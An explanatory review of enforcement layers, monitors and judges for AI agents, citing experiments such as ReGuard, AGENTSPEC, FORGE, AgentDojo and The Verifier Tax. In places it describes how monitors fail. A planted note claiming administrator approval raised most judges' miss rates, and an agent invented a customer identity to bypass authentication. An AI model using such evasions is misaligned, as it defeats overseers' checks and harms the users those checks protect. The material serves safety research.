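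They also prove that no shield can guarantee such a bound without interfering with at least one safe strategy. In essence, their counterexample is a coin toss that sends the agent to one of two places. Each place has a safe action and an action that always ends in disaster, and the overall probability of disaster must not exceed 0.5. A strategy that takes the disastrous action in only one of the places meets the bound exactly, but one that takes it in both always ends in disaster. When the agent proposes the disastrous action in the first place, the shield has no record of what it would have done in the second. If the shield permits the disastrous action in both places, it allows a strategy that breaks the bound, and if it forbids the action in either, it interferes with a safe strategy. The shield observes only one trace, but a bound on probability is a condition on many traces at once,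 like the average well-being in the previous section.

Heck and colleagues offer several compromises. A pessimistic shield assumes the agent behaves as badly as possible everywhere else. This guarantees the bound, but in their experiments the shield permitted only the actions that a classical shield permits. An optimistic shield assumes the safest behaviour elsewhere. It blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, but its guarantee is weaker. A saturated shield divides up the permitted risk in advance, for example by allowing reckless actions only in the first state. It guarantees the bound, and making it any more permissive would lose that guarantee. Their method can approach such a shield step by step using logs of past behaviour, though this can take large amounts of data.

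*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets bounds between 0.001 and 0.05 in simulated environments, the largest of which is a Pac-Man game with about 100,000 states.

### What a learner picks up behind a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues address the common worry that a shield prevents an agent from learning to perform well. They argue that the shield and the environment together form another Markov decision process, so a learning method that converges on such processes still converges, provided that the agent has access to the shield's state. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) claims to prove that an agent trained behind a safety filter can eventually perform as well as one trained to take the constraints into account. In both cases, the agent looks for the permitted behaviour with the highest reward.

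Learning to earn reward behind a shield is different from learning what is dangerous. Könighofer and colleagues tested this with an agent whose rewards encouraged it to win at Snake by cutting off its opponent, a risky tactic. They trained it for 270,000 steps in four ways: without a shield, with a shield that blocked risky actions without a penalty, and with a strict or a permissive shield that also gave a reward of −100 for each blocked action. Each version then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a strict one.

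| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield, no penalty | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, with penalty | 776 | 919 |
| Permissive shield, with penalty | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, the four versions did about equally well. With it off, the agent trained without a shield won most often, because it had learned from many crashes. The agent whose shield had silently blocked its mistakes did worst. Penalties recovered some, but not most, of the difference. Könighofer and colleagues suggest this may be because the shield penalises an action several steps before the collision it might cause, which makes the connection harder to learn.

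The same could happen to the well-being assistant. If its makers train it on engagement behind a layer that silently moves night-time notifications to the morning, and credit the original proposal with the morning's engagement, training would not discourage the model from proposing night-time notifications. This does no harm while the layer works, but if a check crashes and fails open, as those of Reddy and colleagues do, the notifications go out at night.

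Engineers can also add the shield only after training the agent. Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Follow the STARs* that this makes the rules easier to change, because the agent doesn't have to be retrained. Their shield also handles some liveness properties. In a simulated factory, for instance, it makes a robot keep returning to certain cells by raising the probability of moves towards them. An operator can adjust how strongly it does so.

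The shield doesn't contradict Ray's theorem, which requires the layer to leave every compliant agent alone, because it changes the robot's choices before anyone can know whether the robot would have returned by itself. It also relies on a map of the possible moves and on the cells being reachable. A layer around a payment agent could similarly send an overdue confirmation itself, but no layer can bring a user closer to well-being by a known series of steps.

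### The price is a model

Every method so far depends on an accurate enough description of the environment. Alshiekh and colleagues call this dependence the main downside of shielding and argue that it is unavoidable, because without such a description nobody can tell which actions are safe in which state.

Suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 2.5 m/s² instead of 5. Its stopping distance is then 80 metres, but the layer still calculates 40. It starts to brake hard at 41 metres, and the car hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s. The layer calculated correctly, and the proof is still valid for a dry road. In the safety game, too, the system counts as the winner as soon as the environment does something the abstraction rules out, so the proof doesn't cover what happens afterwards.

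Several methods reduce this dependence. *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2019) tries to keep the proof valid when the model is uncertain. In *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020), Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues describe work by Pranger and colleagues, who re-estimate the model's probabilities during operation and periodically compute a new shield. The shield of Anand and colleagues requires information about which moves are possible, but not about how likely their outcomes are. Each method still starts from some description of how the environment can behave.

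The description is easy to write for the assistant's notification limit, because the layer itself decides whether the count goes up, but much harder for well-being. A cautious abstraction would have to allow for a user's well-being falling whatever the assistant does, since people fall ill and lose jobs. The environment could then win the game from every state, so there would be no shield to compute. A less cautious abstraction would produce a shield, but the shield's proof would depend on a theory of how notifications affect people.

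### Learning the monitor and the way out

Language-model agents work in environments that engineers can rarely describe as an automaton. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2026) therefore train a guardrail to estimate what a shield would calculate. They start from a margin that measures how far a state is from failure, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the money left in a budget. The value of a state is the smallest margin the system will ever reach from there if it does its best to avoid failure. States with a value of zero or more form the safe set. For the braking car, the value has an exact formula, *h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*a*), but the guardrail has to learn its values from experience.

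The guardrail, ReGuard, is a small language model with about a billion parameters, fine-tuned by reinforcement learning in a simulator. It monitors the agent by estimating the value that would follow each proposed action. If the estimate is positive, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, ReGuard's fallback policy replaces it with the action that has the highest estimated value. Because ReGuard needs no access to the agent's parameters, the same guardrail can protect different agents.

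In one test, the models steered a simulated car around obstacles using a written description of the scene. ReGuard's fallback policy, driving throughout, reached the goal in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. GPT-5, with no special training and its reasoning set to the minimum, reached the goal in 39.5%. A comparison system with direct access to the car's true position reached the goal in 85.2% and failed in 13.2%, so some of ReGuard's failures may have been hard to avoid.

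Pandya and colleagues also tested a monitor trained to predict only whether the next action would cause a crash. When it stopped the simulation at the first sign of danger, the car rarely crashed but didn't reach its goal any more often. Adding a separate recovery policy hardly helped, because the monitor usually detected the danger too late for recovery, as in the opening example. ReGuard did better partly because its monitor and fallback policy were trained together.

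A shopping task shows the same problem without any physics. An agent had to get a cart of seven items worth $469.89 under a $50 budget by removing at most five of them. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters removed items costing $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. After the third removal, taking out the two most expensive remaining items would still have left $50.99 in the cart, so the model could no longer meet the budget.

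ReGuard succeeded with seven of the eight starting carts. GPT-4o, without special training, also succeeded with seven, and the Llama model succeeded with five. Eight carts are too few to separate the methods reliably. This task doesn't need a learned guardrail, because a short program can check whether removing the most expensive remaining items would meet the budget. Learning is more useful for tasks where nobody can write such a program.

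In a third test, ReGuard could only give advice to a simulated driver, played by another language model. The experimenters supplied the correct manoeuvre, and ReGuard had to word the advice. Failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4% with an ordinary driver, but only from 67.8% to 57.1% with one who ignored advice that didn't sound urgent. Because the layer couldn't execute the safe action itself, the outcome depended on whether the driver followed the advice.

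ReGuard gives up the proof that a computed shield provides. A computed shield is correct for every behaviour its abstraction allows, including untested behaviour. ReGuard's monitor is only an estimate, and in the driving test it classified as unsafe just 56% of the proposed actions from which ReGuard's own fallback policy could not recover. ReGuard's failure rate was measured in one simulator and sets no limit on failures elsewhere.

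The method also still needs a model. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that training requires a simulator that reliably reports harmful outcomes, and that many tasks for agents have none. To train such a guardrail for the well-being assistant, its makers would need a simulator of how thousands of notifications affect a person's life.

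## How is intent turned into invariants, and what is lost on the way?

Every monitor and shield starts from a rule that somebody has already written. The makers of the well-being assistant start from the purpose of making an app that is good for its users. They might decide that this means, among other things, not pestering people, and settle on "at most three notifications a day". An engineer then writes code that counts notifications and compares the count with the limit. The code doesn't include the reason for the limit, so the layer blocks a fourth notification even when the user would have welcomed it.

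### Six forms of invariant

Rules for enforcement layers commonly take one of the forms below.

| Form | A rule for the assistant | What the layer has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | Send a notification only if the user currently consents | The consent record |
| Order of actions | Send a message to a user's friend only after showing the user the draft | Which drafts the user has seen |
| Cap or quota | Send at most three notifications a day | A count for each user and date |
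| Information flow | Let nothing from the user's private diary influence a notification | What the model had read when it wrote the notification |
| Semantic predicate | Send no manipulative notification | A judge's estimate |
| Floor on a measured outcome | Send no notifications while the user's weekly well-being score is below 4 out of 10 | A measurement of well-being |

The first three rules need only a clock and accurate records. The rule about the diary needs a record of influence, which is harder to keep. The last rule restricts notifications because the layer can't directly block a fall in well-being. Rules lower in the table are closer to the assistant's purpose, but they depend on facts that are harder to establish.

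### Rules with a trigger, a check and a response

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, present a small language for writing such rules. Each rule names a trigger, which is an event such as a proposed action, a change in the environment or the end of a task. It then lists predicates, functions that return true or false. If they all return true, the layer carries out the rule's enforcement. In this notation, the assistant's quiet hours would look like this:

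```
rule @quiet_hours
trigger send_notification
check is_quiet_hours
enforce stop
end
```

Instead of stopping the agent, a rule can request the user's approval, run a predefined action, or prompt the agent's language model to examine the problem and plan a correction. The last option is weaker because it relies on the model that made the faulty proposal.

In one example, a user tells an agent to send 100 dollars to her son Bob. She might later also know a colleague called Bob, so a rule requires her approval for any transfer to someone who isn't a verified family member. She wants the money to reach the right person, but the rule only checks whether the recipient is on a list of verified family members. It would still let through a payment to an uncle called Bob without asking her.

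Wang and colleagues tested the language in three settings. In the first, a programming agent received 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories, and the rules came from detailed descriptions of the risks. Wang and colleagues report that the rules stopped over 90% of unsafe executions. According to the counts for each category, the agent tried to run code 422 times and the rules flagged 333 of those programs. Most of the unflagged programs were in two categories where the agent's code did not contain the fault that the instructions asked for.

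The rules also flagged code that did no harm. When Wang and colleagues inspected the 333 programs, they allowed 58 to run. These included all 24 programs flagged for unsafe deserialisation (rebuilding a program's objects from stored data that might be malicious). The data in those 24 programs was a harmless object defined in the script itself.

The second agent controlled a household robot. Without rules, it carried out up to 79% of the hazardous instructions in a category. With rules, it carried out none, and its success on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule covered 96 of the 250 risky scenarios. It stops the robot before it pours something, unless the target is on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. In the third setting, a self-driving system using rules adapted from earlier work obeyed the law in all eight scenarios. Evaluating the predicates took about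 one to three milliseconds where Wang and colleagues measured it.

These are good results for hazards that someone has already described. Wang and colleagues guarded against overfitting by developing rules on a tenth of the cases and testing them on the rest. But the test cases came from the same hazard categories, so they can't measure how well the rules handle a kind of harm that nobody thought to list.

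### Rules about what influenced an action

A list of past events is not enough to track information flow. Suppose the well-being assistant consists of two agents that run at the same time. One reads Maria's private diary to prepare a summary that only she will see. The other fetches the weather forecast and proposes a notification about rain. In a single log of both agents, the diary access comes before the notification. A rule against sending anything after a diary access would therefore block the notification, even though the diary had no influence on it.

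Keeping a separate log for each agent doesn't solve the problem. If the first agent reads Maria's diary and tells the second that she has been feeling lonely, the second agent's log shows a message from the first agent but no diary access. A monitor that reads only this log would allow a notification based on the diary.

Palumbo and colleagues therefore built their monitor, FORGE, around a graph. Each message, tool call and tool result is a point in the graph, and an arrow runs from one event to another if the first may have influenced the second. Events in concurrent agents have no arrow between them unless information passed from one to the other. When an agent proposes an action, the monitor follows the arrows backwards to find everything that may have influenced it.

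The rules are in Datalog, a language that computer scientists originally developed for querying databases. For the diary, they could be:

```
FromDiary(e) :- DiaryEntry(e).
FromDiary(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), FromDiary(d).
Deny(a) :- Notification(a), FromDiary(a).
```

The symbol ":-" means "if", and a comma means "and". The first line labels every diary entry. The second labels any event that depends on a labelled event. This rule refers to itself, so it works however many messages and summaries lie between the diary and the notification. The third line denies any notification that carries the label.

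Datalog is less expressive than an ordinary programming language, so evaluating its rules on a finite set of facts always ends with a single answer, in time that grows only polynomially with the number of facts. In the airline experiments, the median check took less than a millisecond. Rules can also derive permission to act. If one rule allows an action and another denies it, the monitor denies it. If no rule applies, the monitor follows the operator's chosen default.

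FORGE can't observe which parts of its input a model used, so its graph treats each message as dependent on the whole history the model received. If the agent that writes notifications has read the diary, every later notification from the same context counts as influenced by it, even one about rain. This is the cautious choice, because a dependency missing from the graph can hide a violation.

Palumbo and colleagues tested the approach on a group of agents that look for links between drugs and health outcomes. Each agent needed approval before querying a database of drug labels, and the approval covered only that agent's current session. Enforcing this requires a log that records who received each approval, not just that approval was given. The agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials without the monitor and none with it. They reached the correct conclusion in all 15 trials in both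 cases.

A test on AgentDojo, a benchmark that uses planted instructions to try to divert an agent from its task, separates the quality of the rules from the quality of their enforcement. The agent used GPT-4o, now an old model. Every configuration in the table also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which is itself a simple defence.

| Additional defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
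|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| Model-selected list of permitted tools | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE with a strict information-flow policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.3% |
| FORGE with a provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.2% |

The intent "do what the user wants and not what an attacker wants" can be turned into either a strict policy or a provenance policy. The strict policy forbids any consequential action once untrusted text has entered the agent's context. Under the provenance policy, whether an action is allowed depends on whether the user requested its effect and whether the destination came from an acceptable source. The same monitor enforced both policies, and both stopped nearly all attacks, but the strict one lost much more of what the user wanted, as the agent completed almost twice as many tasks under the provenance policy.

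The few remaining successes involved the agent's final written reply, which the monitor did not check in this deployment. This may be a small gap for an agent that books flights, but a well-being assistant affects its users mainly through what it writes to them, so its makers would have to treat every reply as an effectful action.

### Translating ordinary language

Most organisations write their policies as staff handbooks, terms of service and mission statements, which someone has to translate into a formal language such as Datalog. Palumbo and colleagues did this for a simulated airline and a simulated shop, whose policies ran to hundreds of lines. One of the resulting rules denies a booking with checked bags if the customer didn't ask for any. With three recent models as agents, average task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the shop, but it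 fell slightly in both for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

The increase suggests that the translation preserved most of what mattered for these tasks. But the bag rule depends on a fact that the monitor has to extract from conversation. The Datalog is exact, but if a customer writes "I'll have my skis with me", somebody must still decide whether this counts as asking for a bag.

Language models can write the rules too. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1, then among the strongest models available, a description of each agent and its tools, along with three sample rules. For the programming and household agents, they also gave it a tenth of the risky cases as examples. Its rules caught 87.26% of the risky code in the remaining cases. Many failures came from rules that followed the examples too closely. When asked to protect important configuration files, o1 sometimes listed only the files it had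 seen and left similar ones unprotected.

The results for the household robot are less clear, because Wang and colleagues describe the 95.56% figure in two ways. In one place they call it the precision of the rules, meaning the share of blocked cases that really were risky, and in another they call it the share of risky cases that the rules stopped. The second description is the definition of recall, which they report separately as 70.96%. If that recall is right, the rules missed about 29% of the risky cases, and 95.56% must be the precision.

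The individual mistakes are more informative than the averages. The model turned a guideline against pouring liquids unsafely into a ban on all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a plant. Another rule was meant to keep unsuitable objects off the stove but failed to exclude a kettle full of wine. For the self-driving system, the model's rules prevented violations in five of the eight scenarios. In one of the failures, a speed limit for fog and rain applied only to the fast lane.

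Researchers have also measured translation into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal language for describing a planning problem's objects, starting state and goal. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a systematic review of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations had the right meaning. They warn that translations tend to be grammatically valid far more often than they are correct, which creates false assurance because a grammar check misses errors in meaning.

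These percentages don't apply directly to a rule like "at most three notifications a day". A PDDL problem describes a whole situation, so there is more to get wrong, and newer models may do better. Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main findings the lowest certainty rating because each rests on only one or two studies in a narrow domain. The figures are still a reason to check a translated policy before deploying it.

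Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking that at least one formal rule covers each requirement in the original text, and that the text justifies each formal rule. The ban on pouring would fail the second check and the incomplete list of configuration files should fail the first, provided the reviewer understands what the original sentence was for.

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical check. A language model drafts rules from descriptions of the tools and records of harmless tasks and of earlier failures. The rules refer to a fixed set of features, each with a few possible values. The Z3 solver then searches for a combination of values that the rules permit but a separately written safety assertion forbids. If it finds one, the rules need revision. Once no such combination exists for any assertion, an administrator reviews the rules and the system deploys them.

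For the assistant, the features might be whether it is night, whether the user consents and whether the message is a reminder. Suppose a drafted rule permits all reminders, and an assertion forbids messages without consent. The solver would return the case where a reminder goes to a user who has withdrawn consent, a conflict that a person reading forty rules could easily miss.

While the agent runs, a language model only fills in features that require understanding text, such as whether an address came from an untrusted email. A fixed program then makes the decision, so the model can't use its own reasoning to justify an exception, but a wrong value can still produce a wrong decision. The solver compares the rules only with the assertions, so it can't find a problem with how the rules treat frightening messages unless someone has written an assertion about them.

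### The price of a judge

"Send no manipulative notification" may be the most valuable rule in the first table, but it depends on a judge. In the set-up that Ray studies, the judge gives each action a risk score, and the layer blocks every action that scores at or above a threshold. The layer can let a violation through (a miss) or stop a legitimate action (a false block). Raising the threshold reduces false blocks and increases misses.

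The Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that, for any fixed information about an action, each rate of misses has a minimum rate of false blocks. A better judge can get closer to this minimum, but lowering it takes more information, such as the earlier conversation.

Ray measured the trade-off with 23 judges, including small open models, commercial models and dedicated safety classifiers. They scored 97 ordinary user requests and 35 attackers' goals from AgentDojo. Given one instruction of each kind, the judges would rank the attacker's goal as riskier between 66% and 86% of the time, depending on the judge. Larger models weren't consistently better.

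A method called conformal calibration can set the threshold so that the miss rate has a guaranteed limit. The operator collects *n* known violations and has the judge score them. If a new violation comes from the same population, its score is equally likely to hold any of the *n* + 1 ranks (ignoring ties), so the chance that it falls below all the others is 1/(*n* + 1). Setting the threshold at the lowest of the *n* scores therefore guarantees a miss rate of at most 1/(*n* + 1), averaged over possible calibration samples. An operator who can tolerate more misses can raise the threshold to the second-lowest score, the third-lowest, and so on.

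Ray repeatedly split the instructions into halves, calibrated on one half and tested on the other. A half contained at most 18 violations, so even a threshold at the lowest score could not guarantee a rate below 1/19, or about 5.3%. The procedure could therefore meet its 5% target only by blocking everything, which it did for all 23 judges. Ray describes this as a small-sample effect, not a property of the method. With 19 violations, the procedure could have set a threshold, though not necessarily a useful one.

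With a target miss rate of 10%, the threshold was the lowest score among the calibration violations, so a single violation that looked harmless could lower it. For Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, the layer then missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of legitimate requests. With a target of 20%, it missed 13.8% of violations, but the upper bound on this estimate was 26.4%, too high to confirm that the layer met the target.

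Judges can need much less compute than this. On a separate set of 60 tool calls that Ray compiled, a model with 7 billion parameters met the 10% target with 6.4% misses and 3% false blocks, though the violations in that set were easier to recognise from the action alone.

The AgentDojo labels depended on where an instruction came from, not on how dangerous it sounded. "Send the money to this account" is legitimate from the user but an attack from a web page, and the judges were given only the instruction. Models from seven vendors agreed more closely with one another than with the labels. This may be because they were judging something different from what the labels measured, although Ray doesn't claim to have established the cause.

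Another experiment also suggests that context matters. Ray built 123 pairs of cases with identical actions, where the instruction came from the user in one case and from untrusted tool output in the other. A 7-billion-parameter judge that could see the source gave the unauthorised version a higher score in 116 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter judge did so in only 15 pairs and gave equal scores in the other 108. Some judges can therefore use the source of an instruction, but only if the layer supplies it.

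Ray's basic method also requires more labelled examples as the number of decisions grows. Suppose the assistant makes 90 notification decisions a month and its makers want at most a 5% chance that any manipulative notification gets through in that time. The method divides the permitted risk equally, which leaves about 0.056% for each decision. The makers would need at least 1,799 labelled examples of manipulative notifications to set any threshold short of blocking everything. Ray also proves a version that avoids the division by treating a whole episode as one example, but the makers would then have to label entire months.

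Both versions assume that violations in use resemble those in the calibration set. Ray tested disguised violations by adding a short note to the text that the judge reads, claiming that an administrator had already approved the action. With the threshold fixed at the middle of the scale, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges. Gemma-2-9B's rose from 23% to 80%. The results for the other three judges, including two Claude models, were inconclusive. A spending cap isn't vulnerable to such a note, because it checks only the amount.

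### Exact rules and a judge together

A layer can use exact rules for what a program can count and a judge for the rest. An intent-governed design does this by binding each action to a written mandate that the agent can't change. The mandate comes from a person accountable for the system. It states the goal in ordinary language, sets hard constraints that a program can evaluate, and gives guidance for borderline cases. It also has an expiry date and names someone to decide cases it doesn't cover.

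Each proposal goes through up to two stages. First, a program checks it against the hard constraints. If it satisfies them all, a judge compares it with the goal and the guidance, and either lets it through, refuses it or refers it to the named person. The judge can't override a refusal from the first stage, so the hard constraints hold however badly it performs. However, its false blocks add to those from the hard constraints.

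Suppose the mandate for the well-being assistant includes the limit of three notifications and an instruction not to make users anxious about their friendships. The model proposes its second notification of the day: "Anna might be upset with you." The counter allows it, but the judge compares it with the guidance and refers it to a person.

The model might instead propose "Anna has been quiet lately." This could worry the user just as much, but it doesn't mention anyone being upset and may even be true. A known failure of such designs is that a proposal can meet the wording of a vague constraint while defeating its purpose. The judge is meant to catch this, but it is as error-prone as any other judge, and the model may also supply a persuasive justification for its proposal.

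Referring doubtful cases to a person has limits as well. If the reviewer receives 200 harmless referrals a day, she may start to approve them without reading closely, and then approve a harmful one. Making the judge less sensitive would reduce the number of referrals but let more harmful cases through.

### Why some gap remains

Better languages, translations and judges can all narrow the gap between rules and intent, but economists who study contracts have long argued that such a gap never closes completely. A contract is incomplete if it does not specify what the parties should do in every situation that might arise. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, partly because nobody can foresee every situation and partly because writing down even the foreseeable ones costs too much. Courts also cannot verify some terms that the parties understand perfectly well, such as a promise to work with enthusiasm.

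*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the reward a designer gives a machine to an incomplete contract between an employer and an employee. In one example, a robot earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase stands in its path and the reward doesn't account for vases, the robot has no reason to avoid knocking it over. A human worker whose contract also left out vases would walk around it, because she knows that her employer would want her to and that others would hold her responsible for the damage. Law, custom and common sense fill the gaps in her contract, but the robot has none of these unless someone builds them in.

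Invariants are incomplete for the same reasons. The makers of the assistant may write careful rules about notifications and later add a feature that counts how many days in a row someone has opened the app. If nobody foresaw that feature, no rule covers it. They could list many kinds of manipulative wording, but the list would take endless work and still omit some. They know what they mean by well-being, but the layer can't verify it, just as a court can't verify enthusiasm. More time spent writing rules helps with the first two problems but not the third.

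The analogy is imperfect because an employee usually wants to keep her job and her reputation, so she may follow the spirit of a contract that she could exploit. A program that compares a count with a limit does not understand the spirit of its rule, and the model that makes the proposals may or may not, depending on its training. If that training rewards only what the makers measure, it gives the model no reason to protect the rest, and a theorem on omitted attributes gives conditions under which optimisation damages it.

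Contracts also work despite their gaps because someone has the authority to decide cases the text doesn't cover. In an enforcement layer, the default decision plays this role. If the layer allows whatever no rule forbids, the model can take any action its makers failed to foresee. If it forbids whatever no rule allows, an oversight makes the system less useful instead of less safe. This second default suits payments, where an operator can list the permitted recipients, but it suits conversation badly. If the makers restricted the assistant to a hundred messages approved in advance, it could send nothing manipulative that they had not read and accepted, but it would have little to offer a user who writes that she has just lost her job.

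## What do language-model agents do when a layer blocks them?

Even with good rules, an enforcement layer will sometimes block an action the model proposes. A language-model agent chooses each action based on a text record of what has happened so far, so a refusal in that record may change what it does next. Ray's theorem, by contrast, treats a blocked action as having no effect.

Suppose the well-being assistant proposes a notification at 22:40 and the layer refuses it. The assistant might wait until seven the next morning, propose the same notification repeatedly, abandon the task it was part of, or achieve the same effect in a way that no rule forbids. None of these responses breaks the rule on quiet hours, but some may leave the user much better off than others.

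Counting violations therefore doesn't distinguish these responses. The safe success rate, the share of tasks completed correctly without any violation, is more informative.

### The Verifier Tax experiment

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, measured this rate on τ-bench, the predecessor of the benchmark that Reddy and colleagues used. The agent serves simulated customers of an airline (50 tasks) or a shop (115 tasks), and it completes a task if the database ends up in the right state. They compared three designs:

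- Tool-Calling has no layer. The software executes the model's requests immediately.
- Triad uses the same model three times with different prompts, first to plan, then to act, and then to check the proposed action against general rules of good practice.
- Triad-Safety works in the same way, but the checking prompt also contains the company's policy.

When the checking model (the verifier) rejects a proposal, the acting model receives the criticism and tries again. After three rejections in one turn, the last proposal goes through anyway, so this layer is not strict.

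The experiment used two open models, GPT-OSS-20B with up to 15 turns per conversation and GLM-4-9B with up to 30. Each design attempted every task three times with each model, for 2,970 episodes in all. An episode counted as unsafe if the agent changed data before verifying the customer's identity, made an irreversible transaction without asking for confirmation, or used data it had invented, such as a user ID.

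| Model and design | Airline: completed | Airline: completed safely | Shop: completed | Shop: completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, Tool-Calling | 22.7% | 0.0% | 21.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, Triad | 25.3% | 0.7% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, Triad-Safety | 23.3% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, Tool-Calling | 28.7% | 0.7% | 4.9% | 2.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, Triad | 26.0% | 5.3% | 5.5% | 4.4% |
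| GLM-4-9B, Triad-Safety | 25.3% | 4.7% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Sah and colleagues report that the verifier intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions, yet the safe success rate stayed below 5% in all but one setting. The designs with a verifier also made 1.6 to 2.2 times as many calls to the model and used 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text. The "verifier tax" in the paper's title refers to this overhead, although part of it comes from the planning step.

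Without a layer, GPT-OSS-20B never completed a task safely, and GLM-4-9B did so less often than with one, so the table doesn't show that the layer made agents less likely to succeed safely. The better interpretation is that this kind of layer had large drawbacks and changed little.

Longer conversations didn't solve the problem. In a separate test with GPT-OSS-20B in the shop, raising the limit from 15 to 30 turns increased completed tasks from 3.2% to 5.2%, and raising it to 80 turns didn't increase them further. GLM-4-9B did need its longer limit. With 15 turns and no layer, it would have completed 17.3% of the airline tasks instead of 28.7%.

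### Invented identities

In the shop, GPT-OSS-20B's most common violation by far was inventing an identifier, which it did in 93.7% of its episodes there. In one, a customer wanted to change a delivery address but was reluctant to share personal details. The agent searched for a customer called John Doe with the postcode 12345. The shop's software accepted this, and the agent completed the task without finding out who the customer was.

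Sah and colleagues describe such inventions as a way of bypassing authentication. But this example comes from the design without a layer, so the agent was responding to a reluctant customer, not a block. It shows that an unsafe route was available, but not that blocking leads agents to take such routes.

The verifier also seems to have missed many of these invented identifiers. With Triad-Safety, at most 157 of GPT-OSS-20B's 345 shop episodes included any intervention, even counting errors raised by the shop's own software. That is hard to reconcile with an interception rate of 94% unless the rate leaves out most of the invented identifiers. Sah and colleagues acknowledge that a verifier that reads only text has trouble telling whether an identifier came from the database or the model invented it.

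A program could check this exactly. They propose, but have not tested, a "strict grounding gate" that would reject any identifier that had not appeared earlier in the session. The gate would need only an accurate record of the conversation and the tool results, so it would not depend on a judge.

### After a rejection

In one airline episode, the agent proposed changing a customer's flights before verifying her identity. The verifier rejected the change and named the missing step. The agent apologised, asked for a passport number or an email address and postcode, and then completed the task safely.

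Sah and colleagues report that such recoveries were rare, and conclude that verifiers can identify violations but agents can't find a compliant alternative. Their own counts suggest a more complicated explanation. Over 95% of 2,414 rejection sequences ended after one rejection, so agents usually had little trouble getting past the verifier. Agents reached the limit of three consecutive rejections in only 28 episodes. In these, the verifier gave the same reason each time, and only one episode succeeded.

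Getting past the verifier did not mean completing the task. But these agents failed most tasks anyway, as a comparison of all the episodes with a verifier shows:

| What happened in the episode | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rejection and no tool error | 21.3% |
| At least one rejection, no tool error | 18.7% |
| At least one tool error, no rejection | 13.1% |
| Both | 7.7% |

A rejection by itself was associated with only a small drop in success. The drop was much larger when there was also a tool error, perhaps because each error uses up turns and makes the conversation harder to follow. Harder tasks may also cause more errors and more rejections, so we can't tell from the table how much of the difference the rejections caused. These figures count every completed task as a success, including those completed unsafely.

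### Fewer attacks and fewer completed tasks

Ray tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen agent on AgentDojo tasks in banking, travel, the chat service Slack and general office work, using planted instructions to attack it. Ray ran 949 episodes under each of three conditions: no layer, a lenient layer that used risk scores from a 7-billion-parameter judge, and a strict layer that used risk scores from a 3-billion-parameter judge.

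| | No layer | Lenient layer | Strict layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls blocked | 0% | 12% | 78% |
| Successful attacks | 45 | 30 | 4 |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

The strict layer prevented most attacks by blocking more than three-quarters of all the actions the agent attempted. The lenient layer's smaller reduction in attacks could be due to chance.

The strict layer was especially hard to justify in general office work, where no attack on this agent succeeded in any of the 560 episodes, even without a layer. The strict layer still blocked 85% of the calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 26.4% to 16.3%.

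Blocking many calls didn't always prevent attacks. With Gemma-2-9B as the judge, a layer in the banking tasks blocked 35% of calls, but successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9 out of 144. Completed tasks fell from 41% to 33%.

Ray then repeated the 389 episodes from the three areas where attacks had succeeded, recording each outcome to compare the same task and attack with and without a layer. Without a layer, 38 attacks succeeded, compared with 9 with the strict one. 34 attacks succeeded only without the strict layer, 4 in both conditions, and 5 only with the layer. Ray explains the last group as a side effect of blocking, because an agent that can't make one call takes a different path, which may lead it into an attack it would otherwise have avoided. With the lenient layer, 29 attacks no longer succeeded, but 22 new ones did.

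These counts are weaker evidence of a side effect than Ray suggests. He ran the same episodes twice without a layer, and the number of successful attacks fell from 45 to 38, even though he had set the models to choose the most likely output each time. Some outcomes therefore change between runs for reasons other than the layer. Comparing two runs without a layer, episode by episode, would show how many attacks succeed in one and fail in the other by chance.

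### What an unguarded log can't show

Ray also makes an argument that doesn't depend on these counts, using two hypothetical versions of the well-being assistant. Without a layer, each version sends one manipulative notification and then stops, so their logs and the scores a judge gives them are identical. When a layer blocks the notification, the first version stops, but the second proposes another manipulative notification.

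The layer has to intervene once with the first version and twice with the second to prevent every violation. This difference can't be predicted from the unguarded logs, because they contain no refusals. Ray proves that no statistical method can reliably recover the difference from such logs and the judge's scores, however many logs there are.

The assistant's makers might test a proposed rule in a common way, by applying it to last month's log and counting the notifications it would have blocked. The count would be accurate for the logged notifications, but they couldn't learn from it what the assistant would have sent after each refusal. For that, they would have to run the assistant with the layer switched on.

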